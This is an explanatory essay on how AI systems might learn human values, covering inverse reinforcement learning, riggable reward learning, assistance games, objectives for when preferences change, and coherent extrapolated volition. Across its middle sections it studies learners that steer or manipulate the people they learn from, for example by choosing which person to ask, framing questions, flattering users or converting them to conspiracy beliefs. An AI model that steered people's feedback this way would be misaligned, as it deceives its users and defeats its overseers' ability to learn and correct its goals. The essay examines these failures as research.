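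A Boltzmann-rational person chooses action a with probability proportional to e^(βQ(a)), where Q(a) is the total reward she can expect from a and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and as β grows, her probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. If β is 1 and cake is worth 2 more to Nora than fruit, she takes cake about 7.4 times as often as fruit, or 88% of the time. An observer can invert the formula to infer values from these frequencies.

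*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) still describes this as the standard model. Economists use the same formula but attribute the apparent randomness to things the person knows and the observer doesn't, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Models of this family can work very well. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers inferred the preferences of drivers and other travellers from 110 million Google Maps trips, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. It presumably helped that most people are quite good at choosing routes.

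The Boltzmann model does badly when people repeatedly make the same mistake. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A Boltzmann model would infer that this person values smoking, and each further cigarette would strengthen that inference. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports simulations in which the researchers knew each simulated person's bias. Assuming Boltzmann rationality instead of the true bias made the inferred rewards far less accurate. But in many cases, knowing the type of bias, such as short-sightedness, was enough without knowing its exact strength.

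Skalse and Abate (*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2022) look for necessary and sufficient conditions under which each standard model of behaviour can be wrong without causing harm. Let R be the person's reward function, g their real planner, and f the planner that the machine assumes. The machine observes the behaviour g(R) and looks for a reward function R′ such that f(R′) = g(R). If the aim is to act well on the person's behalf, the wrong model is harmless when every R′ that satisfies this equation has the same optimal policies as R.

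For a single repeated choice, this condition is easy to check. The Boltzmann formula gives the highest value to the option a person chooses most often, so it finds her best option if she chooses that option most often, whatever the pattern of her mistakes. Otherwise it gets the answer wrong, as it does with the smoker. The assumption of perfect optimality fails more easily. If Nora takes cake 95% of the time and fruit 5%, the assumption implies that she is indifferent between them, because an optimal chooser would never take a worse option.

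The 2024 paper extends the analysis to a much wider class of models, and argues that no realistic model of human behaviour will be fully accurate. It therefore matters how much a small error in the model can distort the inferred values. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a tiny bias in behaviour can produce an arbitrarily large error in the inferred rewards. They also show that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the rewards is at most proportional to the error in the model.

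The Boltzmann formula illustrates both possibilities. When β is 1, the inferred difference in value between two options is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their frequencies. If someone picks the worse option once in 1,000 choices, the inferred difference is 6.9. If she picks it once in a million choices, the difference is 13.8, even though the two rates are less than 0.1 percentage points apart. The inferred difference grows without limit as the rate approaches zero. But if she picks each option at least 5% of the time, changing the rate by 0.1 percentage points changes the inferred difference by at most about 0.02.

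An optimizer could therefore distort the result by targeting choices that people almost always make the same way, where a bias too small to notice can have a large effect. A designer could defend against this by limiting how much a machine infers from very rare choices.

### Assumptions that narrow the choice

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility that machines can learn values. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. The theorem implies that people can't do this just by observing behaviour and favouring simple explanations, so they must share some normative assumptions, perhaps including that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set of such assumptions, together with enough data, would determine the rest.

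They also suggest looking at how a person reaches a decision. In their example, a poker player calls with a hand that loses only if her opponent has four tens. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be trying to seduce her opponent by letting him win, and have judged from his confident play that he has the tens. The rewards in the two cases are opposites. If an observer could read the program she was running, a step that computed odds from the cards would suggest that she wanted the money. But the observer would have to know that a variable labelled "cards" really stood for cards, and human brains don't have even these labels.

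Evans and colleagues build their normative assumptions into a range of possible people, who differ in their tastes, their beliefs, how randomly they choose, how impatient they are, and whether they foresee their own impatience. The algorithm uses Bayes' theorem to find which combinations of these traits best explain a person's behaviour, so it infers values and biases together.

Their model of impatience is hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is the strength of impatience. Suppose k is 1, a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 16, and a doughnut is worth 10. A woman is five steps from the café and will pass the doughnut shop after three. The meal is now worth 16/6, or about 2.7, and the doughnut 10/4, or 2.5, so she sets off for the café. When she reaches the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 10 and the meal only 16/3, or about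 5.3, so she goes in. If she had foreseen this, she might have taken a longer route that avoided the shop.

Evans and colleagues tested their algorithm on someone who ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once, by such a detour. A model that did not account for impatience inferred that she preferred doughnuts, while their algorithm gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café. Of 50 people shown the same three trips, 54% agreed with the algorithm, give or take 7 percentage points. The two percentages are close, but the people's answers were not statistically distinguishable from an even split.

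Joint inference removes some ambiguity that more ordinary data would not, since it can distinguish liking doughnuts from being unable to resist them. But it only compares the kinds of people the designers included, none of whom are anti-rational. The designers also decided that impatience was a bias. If they had decided that what someone wants at the shop door is what she really wants, the machine would have inferred different preferences from the same trips.

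Decisions made under uncertainty are another source of information about a person's values. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, consider a doctor who has to decide whether to treat a patient for a possible heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating someone who isn't having one, and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat someone who is. If the probability of a heart attack is q, treating has an expected loss of c(1 − q), and not treating has an expected loss of (1 − c)q. The doctor should therefore treat the patient whenever q is at least c. An observer can learn c by finding the probability at which she starts to treat. If every diagnosis were certain, she would treat only the patients having heart attacks, whatever c was, so her decisions would reveal nothing about c.

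When the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and Russell's formula implies that 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Essentially the same formula applies if the doctor decides imperfectly because she looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, as long as the observer knows this. If the observer doesn't know which data she ignores, it needs more decisions, and a further technical condition must hold. But if it knows only that her decisions are nearly as good as the best possible ones, even infinitely many decisions don't determine c.

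This removes nearly all the ambiguity about a single trade-off, which is more than joint inference achieved with the doughnuts. This is possible because Laidlaw and Russell assume the doctor prefers correct decisions to incorrect ones, which excludes a doctor who wants her patients to die. They also assume she responds consistently to probabilities. If she treated a 90% chance of survival differently from a 10% chance of death, she would have no single c for the observer to find.

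People may also choose badly because they are still finding out what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) gives the example of someone who tries a range of film genres before deciding that she likes thrillers most. If a machine can assume only that her choices become, on average, almost as good as always choosing her favourite, it can learn her favourite by guessing that it is whatever she chose last. But no method is guaranteed to learn how much she values the other genres, because once she stops watching them, her choices provide no more evidence about them. If the machine can instead assume that she becomes Boltzmann-rational, she will keep watching other genres occasionally, and a machine that knows β can learn the relative values of all the genres from how often she watches each one. Both results require her to have a fixed reward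 function to discover, and she may not have one if Slovic is right that people often construct their preferences while answering questions about them.

A more realistic model of planning can improve predictions without changing the inferred values much. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) assume in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* that people look ahead only a limited distance, which varies with the situation. They tested this on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 driving on a simulated highway. Their model correctly predicted 65% of the pedestrians' actions and 72% of the drivers', compared with 55% and 63% for a standard method. It learned a reward function consistent with the standard method's.

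Better predictions alone can't show that a model has separated values from errors correctly, since the three versions of Nora predict her behaviour equally well. The inferred foresight correlated with how anxious and impulsive participants said they were, which is more useful evidence. It suggests that the planner captured something real about them, though it doesn't establish that the reward function did.

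Several people who make different mistakes can together reveal much more about their values than any one of them alone. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) set a limit on how far each person's behaviour can be from optimal, and keep only the reward functions that respect every limit. In one experiment, simulated travellers crossed a grid with 20 portals, each knowing how to use only one portal. The best policy under the inferred reward function fell 0.389 short of optimal with one traveller, and 0.043 short with 20. The shortfall stayed at around 0.55 for a standard method that assumed noisy optimality, because it treated the travellers' shared mistakes as preferences.

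A reward function under which nothing matters still satisfies every limit, so Nora may still be indifferent. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues avoid this by choosing the reward function that most favours the demonstrators over some baseline behaviour, which they assume to be worse. The limits must also be supplied to the method, and when they are unknown, the researchers treat them as settings to adjust. Someone who set the limits so that cake-eaters counted as nearly perfect and dieters as badly mistaken could conclude that everybody wants cake.

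## Theorems on learners that influence what they learn

An assistant that is still learning what Nora wants while it works for her can change the evidence it learns from. The methods in the previous section ignore this because they treat her behaviour as a fixed record. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) study machines that learn a reward function and maximize it at the same time. Such a machine scores higher if it learns a reward function that is easy to satisfy, so it has a reason to influence the person's feedback. They note that people's biases and inconsistencies could help it do so, even by accident.

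The running example is a child deciding whether to value a career in banking or medicine. She asks one parent and adopts the career that parent names. Banking is easier to succeed in, so she will score 10 if she comes to value banking and 1 if she comes to value medicine. The child stands for the machine, and the parents for the people it learns from.

How much control she has over the result depends on her prior, meaning what she believes about the parents' answers before she asks.

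| Her prior | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | The learning process is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is an independent coin flip | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

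If the parents agree, their shared opinion is a fact about the world, and asking either one reveals it. If their answers are independent, she can't improve her chances of hearing "banker". But half the time the parents disagree, and then her choice of parent decides her career. In the last case, she can choose her career by choosing which parent to ask.

### The definitions

A history h records everything the learner does and observes during the whole interaction. An environment μ determines what the learner observes after each action. Here it is a pair of answers, such as "mother banker, father doctor". The prior ξ gives the probability of each environment at the start. A learning process ρ is a rule that turns a history into probabilities for reward functions, so P(R | h, ρ) is the probability that R is the right reward function after history h. The child's rule gives the banker's reward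 function, R_B, probability 1 once a parent has said "banker", and gives the doctor's, R_D, probability 1 once a parent has said "doctor".

A learning process is uninfluenceable if there is some rule η that goes straight from environments to reward functions and gives the same results. For every R and h:

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h, ξ)

P(R | η, μ) is the probability η assigns to R in environment μ. P(μ | h, ξ) is the learner's updated probability for μ after history h, and Σ_μ sums the products of these two probabilities over all environments. The history then matters only as evidence about which environment the learner is in.

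If the parents agree, η can be "whatever both parents would say". If their answers are independent, no η works. In the environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", a child who asks the mother becomes certain of R_B, while a child who asks the father becomes certain of R_D. So η would have to give both R_B and R_D a probability of 1 in the same environment, which is impossible.

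Unriggability is a weaker condition. Let e(h) be the average of the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after history h. A process is unriggable if, at every point h_m in the interaction, this sum is the same for every policy π:

Σ_h P(h | h_m, π, ξ) × e(h)

P(h | h_m, π, ξ) is the probability that an interaction with history h_m so far will end with the complete history h if the learner follows π. If the parents' answers are independent, the sum at the start is ½R_B + ½R_D whichever parent the child plans to ask. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the sum is R_B when the child plans to ask the mother and R_D when the child plans to ask the father. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

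### Choosing the frame is choosing the parent

When a person's answers depend on how a question is framed, a learner can influence the answer by choosing the frame, just as it could by choosing which of two disagreeing parents to ask. Suppose an assistant knows that someone would choose clean air over a computer but would put a higher price on the computer. If computers are easier to provide, the assistant will score higher by asking her for prices, so its learning process is riggable.

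To rig the process, the assistant needs to predict which frame favours which answer. If frames shifted her answers unpredictably, the process would be unriggable for an assistant that could ask only once, although its choice of frame would still affect the result. Systematic effects, such as people's tendency to overprice long-shot bets, are therefore more useful than random noise to an assistant trying to steer the result.

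A learner can also exploit noise in a person's answers if it can repeat its question and the latest answer counts. Suppose someone answers "banker" or "doctor" at random, with equal probability, each time. A learner that stops as soon as it hears "banker" gets that answer 50% of the time if it can ask once, 75% if it can ask up to twice and 87.5% if it can ask up to three times. The rater who gave the same greeting three different scores would have let such a learner choose among three conclusions.

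Even by rigging, the learner can reach only the conclusions that some course of questioning would produce. The child can't become a pirate, because neither parent would suggest it. Riggability by itself therefore supports only the weak claim that steering can reach conclusions the person was already torn between. How much further a learner could go depends on how many different answers it could get from the person.

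### Why unriggable is not enough

Armstrong and colleagues use a game of chess to show what can go wrong with an unriggable process. A coin flip decides which colour the learner plays. If it plays white, its reward function gives 1 point when white wins, and if it plays black, 1 point when black wins. Before the flip, the learner can take an action that swaps the two reward functions but not the colours.

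Swapping leaves each reward function with a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But a learner that swaps and then plays white gets its point when black wins, so it only has to lose on purpose, which is much easier than winning. The learner therefore swaps. An auditor who checked only how often each reward function came up would find nothing wrong.

They also prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same average reward functions, if the set of possible environments is large enough. But the same averages imply the same best policy, so the chess player's uninfluenceable counterpart would also swap and then lose on purpose.

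The counterpart can also contain reward functions that nobody suggested. For the child with independent parents, one version of the counterpart gives her 1.5R_B − 0.5R_D if both parents would say "banker", which penalizes her for succeeding as a doctor. If the parents would disagree, it gives her ½R_B + ½R_D. When she hears "banker" from her mother, the two cases are equally likely, so the average is R_B, as required. An uninfluenceable process guarantees that the right reward function depends only on the environment, but it doesn't guarantee that this reward function is sensible.

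### Accepting a certain loss

A riggable learner may choose an action that is worse under every reward function it could end up with. Suppose, as before, that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", but asking the mother now lowers the reward by one point.

| | Score after asking the mother | Score after asking the father |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judged by the banker's reward function | 9 | 10 |
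| Judged by the doctor's reward function | 0 | 1 |

Asking the father is better by one point in both rows. But the child asks her mother, because she compares the 9 points she will get as a banker after asking her mother with the 1 point she will get as a doctor after asking her father.

Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal learner with an unriggable learning process never chooses an action that is worse than another under every reward function it might learn. For any riggable process, they show how to construct reward functions that make an optimal learner do so. Suppose action a leads the learner to R₁ and action b leads it to R₂. We can replace R₁ with a reward function that gives 1 after a and 2 after b, and R₂ with one that gives −1 after a and 0 after b. Action b is now better by one point under both, but the learner still picks a, because a earns it 1 under R₁ while b earns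 it 0 under R₂.

The theorem therefore shows that some reward functions would produce a guaranteed loss, not that the learner's actual ones do. Without the fee, the child loses nothing by asking her mother. In practice, though, steering usually means giving something up, such as the time spent asking extra questions, and a riggable learner will do so whenever the reward function it gets in return is easy enough to satisfy.

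### The counterfactual repair

Suppose an engineer tells a machine to maximize whatever reward function someone wrote down and sealed in an envelope an hour ago. The machine cannot change what is in the envelope, so the learning process is uninfluenceable. If the engineer instead specifies the reward function that someone will put in the envelope an hour from now, the machine can write one itself. Armstrong and colleagues fix this by specifying the reward function that someone would have put there if the engineer had never turned the machine on. The machine can still put its own reward function in the envelope, but that gives it no information about what the person would have written.

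The same method works for any learning process. The designers choose a default policy, such as doing nothing. In each environment, the right reward function is the one that the original process would have produced if the learner had followed the default policy.

Armstrong and colleagues tested this in a small simulated grid. Money, worth 10 to a banker, lies one step north of the start, and a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, lies one step south. The father is one step west and the mother two steps east, and every step reduces the reward by 0.1. A learner that asks neither parent treats both reward functions as equally likely. The repaired learner's default policy was to walk to the mother, so the correct reward function was the one she would name. The scores below use that reward function for both learners.

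| Prior | Standard learner | Score | Repaired learner | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | Goes straight to the money | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | Goes straight to the stethoscope | 0.9 |
| Independent answers | Asks the father, who is nearer, and obeys | 2.45 | Asks the mother and obeys | 5.0 |
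| Parents agree | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 |

When both parents would say "doctor", the standard learner can predict the answer and avoids hearing it. It earns 4.9 by its own calculation, because without an answer it still assigns a probability of one half to the banker's reward function.

When the answers are independent, the standard learner does badly only because the designers made the mother the authority. Its behaviour would have been exactly right if they had chosen the father. The repair therefore moves the choice of parent from the learner to the designers. For someone whose choices and prices disagree, the designers would have to decide in advance which counts, and any bias in the frame they picked would remain.

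Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that avoiding rigging is demanding. They expect almost any process that people can modify while it runs to be riggable, so designers have to settle a great deal beforehand. Designers also have to define terms like "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a machine to apply them to the real world. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for a compromise that is almost unriggable but easier to specify and correct. I think designers will need one, since they are unlikely to get everything right before the machine starts.

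### Assistance games

In an assistance game, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the assistant's goal is to maximize the person's own reward function, which it has to learn by watching what she does. If her reward function is fixed before the assistant acts, the learning process is uninfluenceable, and the assistant has a reason to find out what she wants.

An assistant may still do best by distorting what a person tells it. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) describe a person who is equally likely to want any of three things, say tea, coffee or juice. Left alone, she asks for what she wants. If the assistant manipulates her first, she asks for coffee when she wants tea, juice when she wants coffee, and tea when she wants juice. An assistant that knows this can bring tea when she asks for coffee. With the paper's payoffs, leaving her alone and obeying has an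 expected value of 2/3, and manipulating her and decoding her request has a higher one.

Manipulation is advantageous in this example because of the payoffs chosen for it, so the example doesn't show that assistants would often behave this way. It does show that the objective gives no weight to a request's accuracy in itself. The assistant uses the request only as evidence, and a scrambled request that it can unscramble is just as informative as an honest one.

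The assistant may be wrong about how manipulation affects her. Carey and Everitt also consider a second person, whose requests must be decoded differently. An assistant that expects one of them and meets the other has an expected value of −2/3, worse than the 0 it would get by shutting down. Leaving the person alone and obeying gives 2/3 with either of them. An assistant that asked leading questions and then corrected for them would run the same risk, and it can't work out the right correction from behaviour alone.

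### When the person changes

The parents keep their opinions whatever the child does, and the tea drinker still wants tea after the assistant has manipulated her. Carroll and colleagues instead let the system's actions change the person's reward function, so designers have to decide which of the person's successive reward functions the system should satisfy.

One of Carroll and colleagues' test cases is Bob, who hates conspiracy theories until the system turns him into a conspiracy theorist. Another, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but an assistant could push him to, which would make him miserable. The table gives the best policy for each of them under the eight objectives the paper compares.

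| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Bob | Derek |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry until the last step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | The one the person would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
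| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how his preferences develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | The person's at each moment, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Privileged reward | One that the designers choose | Depends on their choice | Depends on their choice |
| ParetoUD | Every one the person could come to have | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

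A recommender system trained on clicks over a long period maximizes something close to real-time reward. Maximizing real-time reward can lead to actions that the person would disapprove of in every state of mind. Carroll and colleagues give an abstract example that could describe an app that flatters its user. She starts in an ordinary mood, in which she gives flattery 0 points and silence 5. Whenever the app flatters her, she is in a good mood at the next step and rates both options 20 points higher. She prefers silence in both moods, but over ten steps the app collects 185 points by flattering her at every step except the last, and only 50 by staying silent.

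This is the same certain loss the child faced. She compared points from the banker's reward function with points from the doctor's, and the app compares points from two moods, as if a point meant the same in both. Someone might object that −100 must be too small a penalty for Bob's first exposure if he really dreads conversion. Carroll and colleagues answer that if Bob could raise the penalty to protect himself, the converted Bob could raise his own ratings in response, and neither would ever have a reason to stop.

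Final reward counts only what the person thinks at the end, so it favours converting Bob even if the system plans only one step ahead. Carroll and colleagues compare final reward to RLHF, in which raters judge a response after reading it, and suggest the similarity may help explain why chatbots trained this way flatter people.

Initial reward protects Bob only if the system learns his preferences before he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If it learns them afterwards, its best policy is to keep him a conspiracy theorist, and to convert him again if he recovers. Retraining may not help, because by then he would ask the system to continue. Someone who controlled when the system learned a person's preferences could therefore decide which ones it preserved.

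Like the counterfactual repair, the natural shifts reward relies on what the person would have wanted if the system had not acted. It fails in Derek's case because, without the system, he would have kept wanting to be a poet. The system is right about this, but giving him what he would have wanted makes him miserable.

Looking only one step ahead removes some reasons to influence people, but not all. Carroll and colleagues consider a simple setting with two reward functions and an irreversible change from one to the other. They prove that if the change allows a higher long-run average reward than the system could get without it, then over a long enough horizon every policy that maximizes real-time reward makes the change. But a system with a short horizon has no reason to avoid clickbait, which earns reward immediately and loses the user's trust later. In one of their constructed examples,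 influence is optimal only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A designer therefore can't rule out influence just by making the horizon shorter or longer.

The two objectives that leave both men alone do so by forbidding a great deal. Constrained real-time reward requires a person's preferences to develop exactly as they would have without the system, which would rule out a tutor that gets a bored student interested in algebra. ParetoUD is less strict, because it allows influence that scores at least as well as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. But it would still forbid an AI trainer from nudging Diana to exercise, for example, if she objects to the nudges when she is tired, even though she is glad of them once she is energetic. The more a person's possible reward functions disagree, the less the system may do, and if Diana could reach a state in which she objected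 to everything, the system would have to remain inactive.

These results come from small invented cases in which the system knows every reward function and how each action changes the person. They prove that each objective can fail but don't show how often it would. Carroll and colleagues argue that assuming full knowledge strengthens their conclusion, since the difficulty remains even when the system has nothing left to learn about the person's preferences.

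Privileged reward avoids the conflict between Bob's two selves by letting the designers pick one reward function in advance. Even a well-chosen function can lead to influence that the person later regrets, as happens if the designers pick Derek's ambition. Carroll and colleagues classify coherent extrapolated volition, which relies on people's idealized wishes, as a privileged-reward objective. They doubt that anyone could reach the ideal state and report from it, so a machine would have to infer those wishes from people who have never been in that state.

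## Thought experiments and arguments about extrapolated values

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) introduces his proposal with an easy case. Fred asks for box A because he guesses it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Anyone who wants to help Fred will care that he would have asked for box B if he had known, and Yudkowsky calls this informed wish Fred's volition. But Fred would need years of education before he could say what a superintelligent AI should do. Yudkowsky proposes that the AI work out what Fred and everyone else would want after such a process, and act on what they would broadly agree on.

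He idealizes people in four ways. The AI should work out what they would want if they:

- knew more, as when Fred learns where the diamond is;
- thought faster, so that someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks sees that three ropes and a teddy bear would do;
- were more the people they wished they were, so that Fred, who wants to kill Steve out of hatred but hopes to become someone who hates nobody, no longer wants Steve dead;
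- had grown up farther together, influencing one another as people do, instead of each reflecting alone in a padded cell.

More knowledge and faster thinking correct mistakes that Fred would recognize as mistakes. It is harder to say who Fred wishes he were. Yudkowsky acknowledges that someone may be unsure what kind of person to become, and that this could affect millions of other decisions. The AI also has to decide whose influence to include when it models Fred as having grown up together with other people. Yudkowsky suggests it might exclude some influences, such as the most appealing trash-talk TV show.

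The procedure is a first version, meant mainly to find out what procedure people's extrapolated selves would prefer, and it can then replace itself with that one. The programmers don't have to get everything right, but the first version has to be good enough to answer very complex questions. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes even this as far too hard for anyone's first advanced AI.

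### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky uses three quantities, which he calls ad hoc, to describe how an extrapolation can go badly. Spread is unpredictability, which is greater if Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow than if he is certain to want one. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred wouldn't want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the present Fred. He would readily agree with a wish at a short distance, need a long education before agreeing with one at a medium distance, and find one at a long distance incomprehensible.

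Someone who chooses clean air over a computer but puts a higher price on the computer has muddled preferences. If her considered view would depend on which question she thought about first, her volition also has spread.

The AI then looks for coherence, which means strong agreement between many people whose extrapolated wishes have little spread or muddle. Unlike in a majority vote, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity could outweigh a mild, muddled one held by 60%.

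The AI also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% probability that our very distant future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. If spread and muddle are too great, the AI should leave the question open and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way.

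In a later remark quoted in the Alignment Forum's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky explains that by "coherent" he meant that the AI should act only on the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that agree. Some readers have taken the word to mean that all the wishes must agree. Where reflection could lead to several conclusions, the AI should keep satisfactory options open instead of picking one. In Arbital's example, the AI would stop a machine from turning people into paperclips but would not interfere with their choice of pizza toppings.

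Inconsistent preferences don't break the proposal by themselves. An optimizer that wanted the AI to act would have to make a conclusion look more coherent than it was. Getting the AI to do nothing would be easier, because the optimizer would only have to create enough muddle or opposition. Later in the essay, Yudkowsky makes the rules about agreement optional, because requiring broad agreement for every change could make a flawed first version too hard to replace. He still insists that the AI must never force an answer.

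### Who chooses the order

The AI can't work out what Fred would conclude without deciding what he would hear. The argument that this makes reflection steerable goes as follows:

1. Reflection needs information, since without it Fred would go on asking for box A.
2. Nobody can take in everything.
3. Something therefore has to choose what Fred hears, and in what order.
4. The order can affect his conclusion.
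5. Whatever makes the choice can therefore influence his conclusion.

A commenter on Armstrong's *Mahatma Armstrong* (2013) makes the same objection. Hearing 100 heartwarming stories might make the commenter care more about other people, while 100 stories of people treating each other badly might have the opposite effect. An idealized person with a vast memory might hear all 200, which would remove the problem of selection, but she would still have to hear some of them first. The evidence for step 4 includes experiments in which the order of moral dilemmas affected even professional philosophers' judgements.

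Someone choosing the order of ten considerations has 10 × 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 options, but these may lead to far fewer conclusions. If Fred simply adds up the considerations, every order leads to the same conclusion. If he is answering a yes-or-no question, the orders can lead to at most two conclusions.

Suppose Fred is deciding whether to give up meat. Seven considerations favour giving it up, three favour keeping it, and all ten are equally strong. The table shows how many of the orders in which he could consider them would lead him to keep eating meat, depending on how he reflects.

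| How Fred reflects | Orders after which he keeps eating meat |
| --- | --- |
| He counts all ten equally | None |
| He counts the first one double | None |
| If the first two agree, he dismisses everything on the other side | 241,920, or one in 15 |

In the last case, a procedure that picked an order at random would have a 1 in 15 chance of leaving him a meat eater. Someone who wanted to steer him, and knew how he reflected, could get that result every time by choosing the order.

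If there were five considerations on each side and Fred counted the first one double, a steerer could choose either answer by choosing which consideration came first. Small order effects therefore support the weak claim, that steering can settle only questions on which a person was already torn. The middle claim, that steering can lead a person to conclusions they would have rejected, requires order effects that compound, so that early arguments change how Fred judges later ones.

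Leaving considerations out can be more powerful than reordering them. Suppose there are 20 considerations, of which 14 favour giving up meat, and Fred has time for only ten. A steerer can show him all six in favour of eating meat and only four of the others. Fred will then keep eating meat even if he weighs all ten equally. But neither omitting nor reordering considerations would lead him to eat only meat, unless some of them supported that.

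Yudkowsky's proposal partly answers this. If Fred's conclusion depends on the order, his volition has what Yudkowsky calls "spread", and the AI should detect this by working through the other orders. To do so, the AI must sample the orders fairly, and the designers must decide whether 14 out of 15 is enough agreement to act on.

Yudkowsky also warns against searching for a result one likes. If the first extrapolation turns out badly, he would allow the programmers about three tries, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future (one bit is a choice between two alternatives, so three tries give log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6). He thinks making sixteen attempts would show incompetence. By the same measure, ordering ten considerations freely gives 21.8 bits. Arbital adds that if a project needed a dozen tries, the version that finally passed would probably be the first whose flaws were all hidden.

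### CEVed to death

Reflection can also go wrong when nobody is steering it and each version of a person chooses the next. Armstrong, whose essay has the subtitle "CEVed to death", imagines this happening to himself:

1. Armstrong 1 wants to value other people more.
2. Armstrong 2 makes himself perfectly altruistic towards humans and starts to care more about animals.
3. Armstrong 3 wonders why humans should count for more, and extends his altruism equally to all sentient creatures.
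4. Armstrong 4 finds sentience ill-defined, so he includes all living things.
5. Armstrong 5 notices that viruses blur the boundary of life, and decides to value everything worthwhile, including art.
6. Armstrong 6 thinks that there is beauty in everything, so he makes himself value everything.
7. Armstrong 7 sees that animals eat one another and destroy valuable rocks. He decides to destroy all life and keep the remaining objects in a world of stasis.

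Each version endorses the next change, but Armstrong 1 would reject the final values. The tenant who swapped her way into a worse flat had the same problem, but her preferences stayed fixed, while Armstrong's change at every step. He claims only that this drift is possible. He also denies that Armstrong 7's values have any authority over him just because they grew out of his own. Torture could probably make him accept any values, and he wouldn't defer to those either.

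Several commenters object that the later versions reason badly. A blurred boundary doesn't make all living things equally sentient, so Armstrong 4 could try to measure degrees of sentience. And "valuing everything worthwhile" is circular, which someone getting smarter at each step ought to notice. These are fair criticisms of the example, but they don't show that every harmful sequence would contain a visible mistake.

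Yudkowsky replied to the essay by imagining showing the sequence to a young AI as an example of what not to do. The AI asks him to identify the first forbidden step and state a general rule that forbids it. Another commenter answers that he isn't smart enough, and asks the AI to make him a little smarter. The AI agrees, but first asks for a rule for which upgrades are safe.

A good rule would stop Armstrong before he destroyed all life, but it wouldn't stop everyone who changes a great deal. One commenter compares the objection to Armstrong 7 with that of an eighteenth-century white man who opposes rights for black people because rights for women might come next. The table shows the results of applying four rules to both men. Most of the rules are based on suggestions in the comments.

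| Rule | Armstrong | The eighteenth-century man |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each version must approve the next | Destroys all life | May come to support equal rights |
| The starting person may veto any outcome he finds objectionable | Stops in time | Keeps his prejudices |
| At most two or three changes | Stops at Armstrong 3 or 4 | May stop partway |
| The later version must convince the starting person in a debate | Depends on the debate | Depends on the debate |

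The commenter who suggested a limit on the number of changes would let the extrapolated person raise that limit later. Armstrong 4 could then remove the limit and continue making changes.

The debate rule has a different weakness, since the later version might win by hypnosis or clever manipulation. Its proposer would ban any method that the other side would consider unfair if it had all the facts. But somebody would have to decide which facts were morally relevant, and another commenter pointed out that this is a large part of what the extrapolation should determine.

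Armstrong wants his initial values to dominate in a serious conflict. He says he must change the path now that he knows where it leads. This resembles the foresight that protected the tenant against the ordinary money pump, but Armstrong has to rely on someone's description of the destination, and an optimizer could describe Armstrong 7's world as one in which nothing beautiful is ever destroyed.

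Yudkowsky considers a similar safeguard, a Last Judge who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. He worries that a judge from 1800 might have rejected the year 2000 because of interracial marriage. In Yudkowsky's scheme, Armstrong 7 would also have to win over the extrapolated selves of the rest of humanity. This protects people against drift in one man's values, but not against drift that most of them share.

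### Choosing the ideal self

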